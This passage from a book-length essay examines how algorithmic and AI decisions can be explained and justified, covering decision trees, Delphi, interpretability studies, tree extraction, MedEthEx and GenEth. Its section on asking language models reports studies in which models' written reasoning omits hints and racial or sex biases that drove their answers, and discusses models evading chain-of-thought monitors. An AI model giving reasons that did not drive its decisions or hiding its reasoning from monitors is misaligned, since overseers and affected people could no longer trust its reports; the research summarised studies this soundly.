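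Voting would not have helped the lender much in the invented example. For each of the two disputed combinations, two of the three trees approve, so a majority vote gives exactly the same decisions as tree A, including the blacklist. Voting reduces the influence of accidents in any one tree, but it does not remove a practice that all the trees have learned from the same labels.

### Is an arbitrary refusal a wrong?

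One good model will therefore refuse some applicants whom another would approve, and nothing about those applicants explains why the lender uses the first. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision is usually not a moral concern in itself. It becomes a moral concern when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because the same person may then be shut out of a wide range of opportunities for no good reason.

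Dix similarly wrote that a refusal of credit by one company is probably not very important, because there are other companies "with differently trained nets (or even people!)". He was more worried about hiring and promotion, and he doubted that anyone would accept a conviction based on a neural network's assessment of guilt. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a case without alternatives, where no bank in the world will approve your apparently excellent application and nobody can find out why. The reason might be that you share a first name with many people who don't pay their debts.

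Creel and Hellman identify a serious harm that examining a single lender would not reveal. Their view of isolated decisions is more plausible for loans than for bail, because a refused borrower can try another bank, while a defendant cannot take his case to a court with a different algorithm. If he would have been released under an equally accurate tree, he is detained because of a choice between trees for which the court may have no reason. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan would add that the first lender owed the borrower a reason even if he finds another lender.

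Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to the decisions so that the same people don't lose everywhere. Santos-Lang proposes another kind of variety in his later work *Moral ecology* (2015). He describes a nurse who can specialise in personal care because colleagues specialise in standardisation and profitability, and he proposes building diverse teams of machines modelled on such human teams instead of mass-producing copies of one machine. He also thinks software should be capable of disagreements it cannot resolve, as successful teams are.

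Trees A and B use the same features and learned from the same labels. They disagree about the ninth applicant because nobody like her had ever applied. If one lender used tree A and another used tree B, she would get a second chance at a loan, but the second lender would not be assessing her on a different basis. The variety he has in mind would require, for example, one lender to judge her by her payment record and another by her income, each for reasons it could state.

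A choice of models also does not guarantee a wide choice of outcomes. When there are more qualified people than places, many allocations may do equally well overall. Using healthcare as a case study, Jain, Wang, Creel and colleagues (2025) found in *Allocation Multiplicity* that the models in the Rashomon set may not reflect this range. One reason is that institutions usually give the places to whoever has the best scores. Another is that biases in society can lead every equally good model to rate some qualified people as risky, so switching models never helps them.

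In such cases, a lottery among qualified candidates can be fairer than any of the trees. If two patients have equally good claims to a kidney, a coin toss gives each an even chance. A tree that separates them because of an accident in its training data gives one of them no chance, and will do the same to the next patient with the same record.

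## What reasons can a neural network give?

A lender with a decision tree can at least read an applicant the path that led to his refusal. A neural network has only weights, so the lender must find its reasons another way. The lender can study how the network behaves on chosen cases, look at what happens inside it, or fit a readable model to its answers. If the network is a language model, the lender can also ask it. Whichever method the lender uses, the reasons must have driven the decision and must be good reasons for it.

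### Killing, letting die and moral principles

In *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013), the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small network to classify acts as permissible or impermissible. In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die, with a motive such as revenge or a consequence such as saving many innocent people. The network receives the description one phrase at a time, and 24 hidden units combine each new phrase with what came before. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on another 267.

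An earlier network of Guarini's was trained on only 22 cases. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, reports that it classified 38 further cases fairly well but could not give reasons for its answers. It could also pick up a bias for or against one sex unless Jack and Jill did exactly the same things in the training cases. The later network could not state its reasons either, so Guarini tried to work them out by experiment.

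Some of Guarini's cases follow a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Guarini labelled it permissible to let another person die to escape a burden imposed in this way, but impermissible to kill for the same purpose. To test whether the network counted killing against an act in general or only recognised the combination of killing and escaping a burden, he gave it the fragment "Jill kills Jack", which it had never seen on its own. The network classified it as impermissible. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless input and kept the escape from a burden, the network classified the result as permissible. Apparently, killing counts against an act in the network and escaping a burden counts in its favour, but killing has more weight.

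This bears on a dispute about whether moral reasons can be stated as principles. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that we need principles, because a fact that counts against one act may count in favour of another. He suggested that neural networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without principles. Guarini defends a modest kind of principle, the *contributory standard*, under which a feature always counts in the same direction, although its weight can vary and other features can outweigh it. "Killing is wrong" can then be true as a contributory standard even if killing in self-defence is permissible.

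The network's hidden units give each case a position in a 24-dimensional space. Along the direction in which the cases vary most, killing, revenge and the suffering of innocents generally move a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence and escape from a burden move it the other way. He argues that this order would be hard to explain if each combination of features worked as an indivisible whole. He adds that a learner that could not carry any tendency over from one case to another would be little more than a lookup table, with no way to judge new cases.

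Guarini accepts that standards may need conditions. Planning usually makes a killing worse, but in a just war it may make killing less bad by keeping it under control. He requires the conditions that determine whether a feature makes an act better or worse to be *surveyable*, meaning that the list is short enough to serve as a premise in practical reasoning. The same idea is central to his earlier paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*. The requirement is also useful for justification, because nobody can contest a reason that has too many exceptions to examine.

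In the small network for the eight loan applicants, arrears lower A1's score but raise A3's, so "arrears count against an applicant" is false of that score unless we add a condition about the address. The condition is easy to state with three features, but it might not be surveyable with three hundred.

Guarini's evidence that these features drove the answers is fairly good, because he changed the input and watched the output change. But by his measure of distance, the hidden units place killing to escape a burden closer to the permissible cases, although the network's final answer is "impermissible". He infers that escape outweighs killing in the first set of weights and that killing outweighs escape in the second. Someone who read the network's reasons from the hidden units alone would therefore have predicted the wrong verdict. He also admits that another measure of distance might give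 a different result. His cases were already divided into phrases such as "kills", which makes separate contributions easier to find.

Finding these reasons in the network does not show that they are good. Killing counts against an act in this network because of how Guarini labelled the cases. If he had reversed the labels, the same analysis would have found an equally orderly standard in favour of killing.

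### Delphi's verdicts

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model, Delphi, on a much larger set of 1.7 million moral judgments of everyday situations. They put it on a public website, which received over four million queries. Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

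*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, reports that Delphi's answers matched the labels on 92.8% of unseen examples. General-purpose language models not trained on these judgments, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, matched 60.2% to 79.5%. The labels came mostly from educated white Americans, so the score measures how well Delphi predicts what such people would say. For example, Delphi classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

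Delphi gives a verdict, such as "it's rude", and no reasons. We can infer some by comparing verdicts, as with the bear. The researchers did this with 259 situations, adding details to simple acts, and Delphi's judgment always moved in the same direction as people's. But comparisons can reveal reasons that nobody would defend. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi called it reasonable to spend $15 on Christmas presents for one's children, okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million, and wasteful to spend $15 billion. Visitors to the website found it easy to get racist and sexist verdicts. Jiang and colleagues mention "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as the kind of query on which Delphi makes mistakes that people rarely make.

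To measure bias, the researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups, producing statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, but with about 6% of those about socioeconomic groups such as the poor and the homeless. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Perhaps Delphi had treated some of the original statements as descriptions of how the world treats poor people, and disagreed because they were inaccurate. Or it may have learned a bias against poor people, which would produce the same verdict.

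The researchers drew on John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers collect people's judgments about many cases and look for the patterns behind them. Delphi learned from an enormous number of such judgments, but the patterns are in its weights, where nobody can read them and assess whether they are reasonable.

A later version, Delphi-Hybrid, partly corrects this. It takes parts and rewordings of a situation, runs Delphi on each, and adds verdicts from ten explicit moral rules, such as "do not kill". It then graphs the contradictions among these judgments and calculates the most consistent overall answer. For "mass genocide for greater good", a reader can see that the rule against killing conflicts with a favourable judgment of "achieve a greater good", and that the system discards the favourable judgment. Delphi-Hybrid did 3.7 percentage points better than Delphi on morally charged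 trick questions and 2 points worse on the ordinary test.

The graph passes the first test because the final verdict comes from it. But many of its entries are Delphi's own verdicts on smaller questions. If someone asks why the system rates shooting a bear as bad, the graph contains no further reasons, because that verdict comes from an opaque neural network.

### Looking inside a small network

Researchers can study how a network reaches its verdicts by examining its internal computations. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, built a network small enough to make this practical. It is a transformer, the type used in today's language models, with only two layers and 104,000 adjustable weights. They trained it on choices from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not save everyone.

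The network's input lists each type of character, how many there are, and which side they are on. The network matched people's choices 77% of the time on scenarios not used in training. Different people made different choices in the same dilemma, so no rule could have matched every choice.

The researchers then generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas and estimated how much each type of character changed the probability that the network would favour a group, after allowing for the size of the groups:

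| Character in the group | Estimated change in probability |
|---|---|
| Pregnant woman | +0.12 |
| Baby in a stroller | +0.11 |
| Girl | +0.09 |
| Boy | +0.08 |
| Homeless person | −0.04 |
| Cat | −0.05 |
| Old woman | −0.06 |
| Criminal | −0.10 |

These figures are useful because they show what the network responds to, and a critic can object to the entry for homeless people without knowing anything about transformers. But they are averages over thousands of invented dilemmas, so they do not explain any particular decision.

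To explain single decisions, Goel and colleagues used a method that gives each input a share of the credit. When the choice was between three men and three criminals, the criminals received 27% of the credit for the verdict. Male and female doctors received about 3% each, although there were no doctors in the dilemma. The network has an input for every type of character, present or absent, and the method can assign credit to any of them. The doctors' share may accurately reflect what happened in the network, but a criminal could hardly accept it as a reason for the decision about him.

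They also looked for the neurons responsible for the network's choices. They calculated a weight for each character from those choices, added up the weights on each side, and predicted that the network would favour the side with the higher score. The predictions matched the network's choices in 92.1% of test dilemmas. They then searched for neurons that carried the score and identified 45 of the 256 in one part of the second layer. When they switched those neurons off (ablation), the match fell only to 90.8%.

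Switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect, so these 45 contribute something. But always choosing the same side would have agreed with the scorecard 77.7% of the time. Goel and colleagues therefore attribute about 8% of the network's advantage over that baseline to the 45 neurons; the rest remains when they are switched off. Because the scorecard came from the network and not from the visitors, the experiment does not measure how much these neurons help the network match human choices.

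Goel and colleagues report that the bias against criminals is almost entirely in the first layer, while a "species bias", a preference for saving humans over animals, emerges mainly in the second. They base this on correlations between the network's internal activity and its biased choices, which are weaker evidence than ablation. Even if the locations are exactly right, they don't make either bias more acceptable. Most people would defend the species bias, yet the same method finds a location for it and for the bias against criminals.

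We would need to argue about whether a past conviction should affect a person's claim to be saved from a car in order to criticise the preference against criminals, and about desert or deterrence in order to defend it. Neither argument would involve a description of the network's layers.

Knowing where a network encodes a preference can still help engineers correct it once somebody has decided that the preference is wrong. Goel and colleagues suggest adjusting the part of the first layer that handles criminal status instead of rebalancing the whole dataset, though they have not tested this. The adjustment may not work, because their ablation had only a weak effect and the network may express the same preference through its other parts.

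### Fitting a tree to a network

The scorecard that agreed with Goel's network 92% of the time is a simple stand-in for it. Other researchers fit stand-ins on purpose, often using decision trees. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik introduced TREPAN, a program that learns a tree from a network's outputs instead of from the original labels.

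When a tree is grown from past cases, fewer cases remain to guide each question further down the tree. TREPAN can make up for this by generating more cases that meet all the conditions so far and using the network to classify them. It first extends the branch where the tree most needs improvement, judged by how many cases reach that point and how often the tree and the network classify them differently. Its questions may also take the form "are at least two of these three things true?", which keeps the tree smaller but makes each question harder to read.

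Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, developed a similar method for any opaque model that one can run:

1. Estimate from the training data which kinds of case are common.
2. Start with a tree that gives everyone the same answer.
3. At a leaf, generate new cases that satisfy the conditions on its path and resemble real ones, and collect the opaque model's answers.
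4. Choose the question that best separates those answers.
5. Repeat, extending the leaf that promises the greatest improvement, until the tree reaches a chosen size.

*Fidelity* is the share of cases in which the stand-in gives the same answer as the original. If $f$ is the opaque model, $T$ is the tree, and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are test cases, then

$$\text{fidelity}(T) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,T(x_i) = f(x_i)\,],$$

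where the term in the sum is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they do not. The formula does not include the correct label. A tree can have perfect fidelity to a terrible network.

The small loan network is easy to explain this way. Tree A gives the same decision as the network for every possible applicant, so its fidelity is 100%. A sufficient reason depends only on which decision the rule gives in each case, so tree A also has the same sufficient reasons as the network. The lender could use these reasons to tell applicants truthfully which facts settled their cases.

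Real networks have too many possible inputs for anyone to check them all, and the trees extracted to approximate them are imperfect. Suppose a network decides 10,000 loan applications and refuses 2,000. A tree extracted from it has 90% fidelity, so the two disagree on about 1,000 applications. If 600 of these are applications that the network refused and the tree would have approved, the tree cannot explain 30% of the refusals, because its rules support approving them.

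A tree can also have high fidelity without explaining any of the network's refusals. If the network had refused only 1,000 people, a tree that approved everyone would have 90% fidelity. For yes-or-no classifications, Bastani and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the F1 score, which ignores cases that both models leave out of the class of interest. If that class is refusals, the tree that missed 600 of the 2,000 refusals and refused 400 people the network approved has an F1 score of 0.74, while the tree that approves everyone has a score of 0. Bastani and colleagues' own trees scored 0.956 against a neural network that diagnosed breast cancer and 0.842 against one for prostate cancer.

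A stand-in can also reach the same decision as the network for the wrong reason. The bare blacklist, which refuses everybody at a listed address, matches the small loan network on seven of the eight combinations, including R4's. A clerk who used it to explain R4's refusal would say that his address was decisive, but the network would have approved him at the same address if he had had a steady income. The clerk's explanation would be false, and it would leave out the one thing R4 might have been able to change.

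Explanations of the same network may differ. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one model that predicted diabetes, generating 20,000 artificial cases to choose each question. On average, 67% of the corresponding questions in two of these trees were identical, compared with 25% for an older method. Even with the better method, about a third of the questions depended on which artificial cases the program happened to generate, so two patients with the same record could receive different explanations of the same prediction.

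### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks institutions should not rely on such stand-ins when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation that matched the original model completely would make the original unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong about some cases. If it is wrong about one case in ten, people cannot trust it, and so they cannot trust the model it explains.

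She also objects to the word "explanation", because a model that imitates another's answers may use completely different features to reach them. For example, one explanation attributed a prisoner's score to his race, although the model that produced the score used only his age and record. She recommends that nobody use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well.

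One reply is that a lender can find the cases the stand-in gets wrong by running both models on each application. If they give different decisions, the lender can withhold the explanation and refer the case to a person. This deals with the 600 refusals in the example, but it requires many referrals. It doesn't solve the problem with R4, because the blacklist and the network give the same decision in his case.

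The philosopher Will Fleisher offers a more ambitious defence in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). He compares stand-ins to idealised models in science, which misrepresent their subject and still help us understand it. Physicists learn about real motion from frictionless planes. Likewise, a simple tree that is false in detail might help a regulator understand what a network generally does.

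I doubt a refused applicant would find this comforting, and Fleisher's comparison suggests why. An engineer who uses a frictionless model knows that friction exists and when it matters, but the applicant does not know what the tree leaves out, and the omission may matter in his case. So Fleisher has a good defence of using stand-ins to study a whole system. Bastani and colleagues present theirs for this purpose, as a way for data scientists to find faults in a model. But Rudin is right to object to using them to tell individuals why they were refused.

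A lender can also avoid the problem by using the extracted tree to make the decisions. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, TREPAN's trees predicted better than trees that other programs grew directly from the same training data, though not quite as well as the networks. If a lender used such a tree instead of the network, the tree's questions would be the actual grounds for the decisions. The lender would have to defend any loss of accuracy, but not the tree's fidelity to the network. It would still need to check whether the tree had picked up a practice like address blacklisting from the network.

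### Asking a language model

A language model can answer in plain English when someone asks why it refused a loan. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain of thought. The text often appears to weigh the relevant considerations on both sides carefully and reach a measured conclusion. Researchers call such text *faithful* if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer.

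Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated language models' ethical competence and found that they mainly checked whether the models' verdicts matched people's, a test that a model can pass even if it gives false reasons for every verdict.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by giving a model a known reason to choose an answer, then checking whether its explanation mentions that reason. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned using it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning.

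A model's reasoning can also omit more serious influences than a professor's opinion. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks changed job candidates' apparent race and sex while keeping their qualifications the same. When the instructions included realistic details about the employer, several leading models favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%. Readers could not have detected this bias from the models' reasoning, which treated race and sex as irrelevant.

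Karvonen and Marks also found directions in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and sex. Neutralising these directions reduced the differences to below 2.5%. This internal method corrected a bias that the models' own explanations had concealed, but the researchers already knew from the interview rates that the bias existed, and from ordinary moral and legal argument that it was wrong.

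Loan decisions have the same problem. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, describes an automated search for facts that change a model's decisions but don't appear among its stated reasons. One model lists facts that might matter, and for each fact the program creates pairs of applications that differ in it. The researchers applied this search to hiring, university admissions and loans. They found familiar influences such as sex and ethnicity, as well as some that few auditors would have thought to test, including how formally an applicant wrote.

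In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Katie Matton and colleagues tested whether language models' explanations cite the facts that affect their answers. They changed one fact at a time in questions about social stereotypes and medicine, measured how much each change affected the answer, and compared the results with the facts the model cited. Some explanations left out the influence of a person's social group, and others attributed the answer to medical evidence that had little effect on it.

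There is less evidence about explicitly moral questions. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Keenan Samway and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 600 trolley problems, dilemmas in which saving some people means letting others die. It classified the reasoning the models wrote before answering and the explanations they gave afterwards. The models tended to appeal to duties before answering and more to good consequences afterwards. This does not show which account, if either, was accurate. But the difference needs explaining, as it would if a judge deliberated about duties and then published a judgment about consequences.

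*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) argues that how well a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing depends on the difficulty of the task. If the model can reach an answer without writing anything down, its text may be a rationalisation. If the problem is too hard for that, the model needs the written steps, and hiding what it is doing becomes much more difficult. This is more encouraging for long calculations than for moral verdicts, because a model usually needs no written steps to say whether it is wrong to kill a bear to please a child.

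All these tests used models that companies have since replaced, and the rates will differ for newer ones. But lenders could always look for respectable reasons after deciding, and a system trained on a vast amount of human writing is very good at finding them. It will therefore often give good reasons that did not lead to its decision.

A lender can check a stated reason by keeping the facts in it fixed and changing the others. Suppose a language model has decided R3's application exactly as tree A would, and gives his listed address and his arrears as its reason for refusing him. The lender should change everything else, including his income, his name and the style of his letter. If any of these changes turns the refusal into an approval, the stated reason is incomplete. If none does, the reason has passed the test, but only for the changes the lender tried. Deleting the arrears instead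 could mislead the lender. The model would still refuse R3, because he also has no steady income, and the lender might wrongly conclude that the stated reason was false.

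## Can a machine learn ethical rules that people can read and endorse?

If a system decided by a rule written in sentences, nobody would have to test whether its stated reasons were its real ones. Several researchers have tried to use machine learning to derive such rules from ethical judgments, so that people can read the conditions, argue about them and accept or reject them.

### Rules from a handful of examples

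One method is *inductive logic programming*. A trainer gives a program a set of examples that the rule should cover, a set that it should not, and any background knowledge the program needs. The program then searches for if-then clauses that cover all of the first set and none of the second.

*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) illustrates this with a customer-service chatbot. The trainer enters an answer that claims, without evidence, that a product is a healthy way to lose weight, and marks it as unethical. From this one example, the program learns the rule that every answer is unethical. The trainer then enters an answer backed by evidence and marks it as acceptable, so the program narrows the rule to answers that no evidence supports. The next two examples both play on the customer's emotions, but only one spreads a false belief. The program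 then adds a second clause, that an answer is unethical if it spreads a false belief.

Anyone can read these two clauses and look for what is missing. For instance, they would allow the chatbot to give out another customer's address, because the address is true and supported by evidence. Dyoub and colleagues also think the method suits ethics because it can work with few examples, and carefully judged ethical cases are scarce.

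### MedEthEx and the refused antibiotic

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, applied the method to medical ethics. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes their first program, Jeremy, which carried out the "moral arithmetic" of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. For each person affected by an action, it multiplied the expected pleasure or displeasure by its likelihood, and it recommended the action with the highest total. The researchers moved on from Jeremy because it could recommend killing one person to save five.

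The Andersons turned to the philosopher W.D. Ross, who held that we have several *prima facie* duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm. Each duty binds us unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross relied on intuition to tell which duty is stronger in a given case, and the Andersons worried that people could then rationalise whatever they felt like doing. They wanted a program to learn the priorities between duties from cases on which ethicists agree.

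Their program, MedEthEx, deals with one kind of dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Forcing the treatment on the patient is not an option. An ethicist scores both actions on three duties:

- Nonmaleficence, the duty to avoid harm, runs from −2, if the action will probably lead to severe harm that could have been prevented, to +2, if it will probably prevent severe harm.
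- Beneficence, the duty to do good, runs from −2 to +2 in the same way, according to how the action affects the patient's quality of life.
- Respect for autonomy is −1 for trying again. Accepting scores +2 if the health worker believes the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if not.

A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free of external pressures, such as lack of money, and internal ones, such as pain or irrational fear.

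Cases differ in how far accepting a refusal respects autonomy (two degrees), how much harm it allows (none, some or severe) and how much benefit it gives up (none, some or significant), which makes 2 × 3 × 3, or 18, possible cases. MedEthEx learned from four of them, each paired with a reversed version as a negative example. Its principle amounts to trying again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some preventable harm or give up a significant benefit, and otherwise accepting the refusal.

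In the first training case, a patient has an infection that will probably kill him, and an antibiotic would almost certainly cure it. He refuses because of long-standing religious beliefs that forbid medication. Accepting his refusal scores −2 for harm, the worst possible, but +2 for autonomy. The principle's first test is whether the refusal is fully autonomous. It is, so the health worker should accept it. If he instead had no religious objection and refused because he was in too much pain to think clearly, the harm would be the same, but accepting would score only +1 for autonomy. The refusal would not be fully autonomous and preventable harm would follow, so the health worker should try again.

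The principle is short enough to check against all 18 cases by hand. It accepts all nine fully autonomous refusals. Of the other nine, it accepts only the two in which nobody is harmed and the patient gives up little or nothing. It could also be written as a decision tree with three questions, about autonomy, harm and benefit.

Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx as comparing weighted sums of duties, but Anderson and colleagues rejected fixed weights as not expressive enough. In their scoring, accepting a patient's refusal scores 3 points higher on autonomy than trying again if the refusal is fully autonomous, and 2 points higher if it is not. Under their principle, some harm outweighs the 2-point difference. Severe harm scores twice as much, so in a weighted sum it would outweigh a 4-point difference, and therefore also the 3-point difference for the man with religious objections. The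 health worker would then have to keep trying to persuade him. A weighted sum could give the right answer if a fully autonomous refusal scored far more than +2, but then whoever chose the scale would already have decided how much autonomy matters.

### GenEth and the driver who does not brake

MedEthEx came with its duties built in. Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe GenEth, a more general program that starts without any duties for the subject at hand. An ethicist enters a case, names its ethically relevant features, and says which of two actions is better. GenEth infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature. It then compares the two actions by subtracting the worse action's scores from the better action's scores.

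Their example is a car that can take control from its driver. These are the differences in score, always in favour of the action that the ethicist preferred:

| Case | Better action | Avoiding collision | Staying in lane | Driver's autonomy | Speed limit | Preventing harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave control | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
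| 2. Driver drifts in and out of the lane | Take control | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to a hospital with a passenger | Leave control | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| 5. Driver goes far above the limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

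A principle in GenEth consists of one or more clauses, and each clause sets a minimum for every difference. If $\Delta d_i$ is the difference on duty $i$, and $v_{i,j}$ is the minimum that clause $j$ sets for it, then the first action is preferable if some clause $j$ satisfies

$$\Delta d_1 \ge v_{1,j}, \quad \Delta d_2 \ge v_{2,j}, \quad \dots, \quad \Delta d_n \ge v_{n,j}.$$

At first, the minimums are so low that every action counts as preferable to every other. GenEth raises them until the principle no longer covers any reversed case, and adds a clause whenever this would exclude a correct one. After case 1, the only requirement is that the better action must not be more than 1 point worse for the driver's autonomy. Case 2 breaks this requirement, so the program adds a second clause for actions that are at least 1 point better for staying in lane. It also tightens the first clause, which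 would otherwise have favoured letting the driver drift. Case 3 fits the principle already. After case 4, an action is preferable if it meets any of these conditions:

- It is at least 1 point better for staying in lane.
- It is at least 1 point better for avoiding a collision.
- It is at most 1 point worse for staying in lane, at most 1 point worse for autonomy, and at most 3 points worse for preventing harm to people.

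This principle fits the first four cases but gets the sixth badly wrong. If the car leaves control with a driver who is about to hit someone, it does 2 points better on autonomy and 2 points worse on preventing harm. That satisfies the last condition, so under the principle the car should do nothing. The program had raised the minimum on preventing harm only far enough to exclude the wrong action in case 4, which did 4 points worse. Once the ethicist enters case 6, the program has to correct the principle. But someone who read it after case 4 could have asked why a car may give up 3 points on preventing harm for the driver's autonomy, without thinking of this particular accident.

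The Andersons also want to use the cases as justification. When a system acts, its users can find the clause that led to the action and trace it to the cases it was learned from. The lender's old loan files provided much less justification, because they recorded only approvals and refusals. A GenEth case also records which features the ethicist considered relevant and how strongly each was present.

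To test their principles, the Andersons compared the program's answers with those of five ethicists on 28 questions from several subjects, including driving and medical treatment. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. One of them worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that ethicist, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. Some of the questions came from the program's training cases. The result is encouraging for such short principles, but the test was small and measured agreement between ethicists and a program that had learned from an ethicist.

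### Are the scores doing the ethical work?

A critic could say that the machine has learned very little ethics. Before MedEthEx is given the case of the man with the infection, somebody has already decided that autonomy, harm and benefit are the duties that matter, and that his religious belief leaves him fully autonomous while an irrational fear would not. A health worker who regards the belief as irrational would enter +1 instead of +2, and under the same principle she should then keep trying. The program combines the scores after people have made the most contested judgments.

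The Andersons have a partial reply. The only assumptions built into GenEth are that actions have relevant features in various degrees and that there are duties to increase or reduce those features. The program works out the particular features and degrees with an ethicist. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, it reports a contradiction, and the ethicist must change a verdict, name a feature that distinguishes the cases, or use a finer scale. The scores can therefore be corrected as more cases are added. The Andersons also say that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree, and that the program can at least show whether the disagreement is about features, degrees or weights.

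This answers the complaint that the programmers built in their own ethics, but the ethics still comes from people. That may help with justification. Swartout's medical program could justify lowering a dose only because its makers had written down the principle behind it. Likewise, a patient's family can challenge the +1 that a health worker entered for autonomy, and the worker can defend it by describing the patient's state of mind. They could not do this with a weight in a neural network. However, the contradiction check catches only inconsistency, so it would not flag the scores of an ethicist who consistently treated religious refusals as irrational.

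### Using a neural network to improve a readable model

The Andersons relied on an expert to notice missing features. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, used a neural network to find them. They studied about 12.5 million choices about which of two groups of pedestrians an empty self-driving car should hit. The choices came from the Moral Machine website, which also supplied the data for Goel's small transformer.

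Their readable model gives each type of character a value and adds up the values on each side. It then adds or subtracts something for each moral principle that applies there:

$$v_{\text{side}} = \sum_i u_i\, l_i + \sum_m \lambda_m f_m.$$

Here $u_i$ is the value of character $i$, and $l_i$ is 1 if that character is present and 0 if not. In the same way, $f_m$ records whether principle $m$ applies, and $\lambda_m$ is its importance. The model uses two principles, one against making the car swerve and one against sparing people who are crossing illegally. The side with the higher value is more likely to be saved. The researchers compared this model with simpler versions and with a neural network:

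| Model | Accuracy on new choices |
|---|---|
| Every character has the same value | 57.1% |
| One value for humans and another for animals | 63.0% |
| A separate value for each type of character | 73.2% |
| Separate values and the two principles | 76.3% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

Overall, the network predicted people's choices only slightly better than the readable model. To find what the readable model was missing, the researchers picked out the dilemmas in which the network did much better and sorted them into groups. In one group, a pregnant woman is crossing illegally and a cat is crossing legally. About 78% of people saved the woman. The network predicted 80% and the readable model only 41%, because it counted against her that she was crossing illegally and that saving her required a swerve. Most people apparently set those considerations aside when the choice is between a human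 and an animal. They did something similar when the two sides differed mainly in age, and saved the younger person.

Agrawal and colleagues then added six facts about each dilemma to the readable model: whether it set humans against animals, old against young, more people against fewer, fat against fit, male against female, or high status against low status. The model's accuracy rose to 77.1%, almost the same as the network's. They could also see what to add next, since people were much less willing to save humans from the car if all the humans were criminals.

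This is a good use for an opaque model. People use the network to find what is missing, put it into words, and make the predictions with a readable rule. But the method selects whatever improves the predictions, whether or not it ought to affect the choice. Most people would be happy to see "save humans before animals" in a rule for cars. The same procedure also added social status to the model, and if visitors to the website favour executives over homeless people, a better model of their choices will reproduce that preference.

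### How twenty people chose between kidney patients

The Moral Machine data record what people chose but not how they decided. Keswani and colleagues asked people to explain their decisions in twenty interviews about donor kidneys. Participants imagined themselves on a hospital committee and compared pairs of patients, who were described by facts such as years of life gained, dependents and time on the waiting list.

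Ten of the twenty participants treated at least one feature non-linearly. One considered whether a patient had children but not how many, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations" whether one child or two might lose a parent. Others thought time on the waiting list mattered only after about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Some participants ranked the features and looked at the second only if the patients were close on the first, while others gave each patient points.

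People who relied on the same feature could have different reasons for doing so. Some favoured patients who had waited longest because they probably needed a kidney most urgently, some because they had suffered longest, and some because it was their turn. If a patient has waited eight years but is in stable health, the first reason may not apply, though the third still does. A model that has learned only that waiting counts in a patient's favour contains no information about which reason applies.

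One of the four participants who changed their minds first said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not matter, but later used them as a sign of quality of life. Some of the six who were unsure of their judgments wanted more information about the patients. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted people to use it cautiously and, in most cases, with considerable human oversight.

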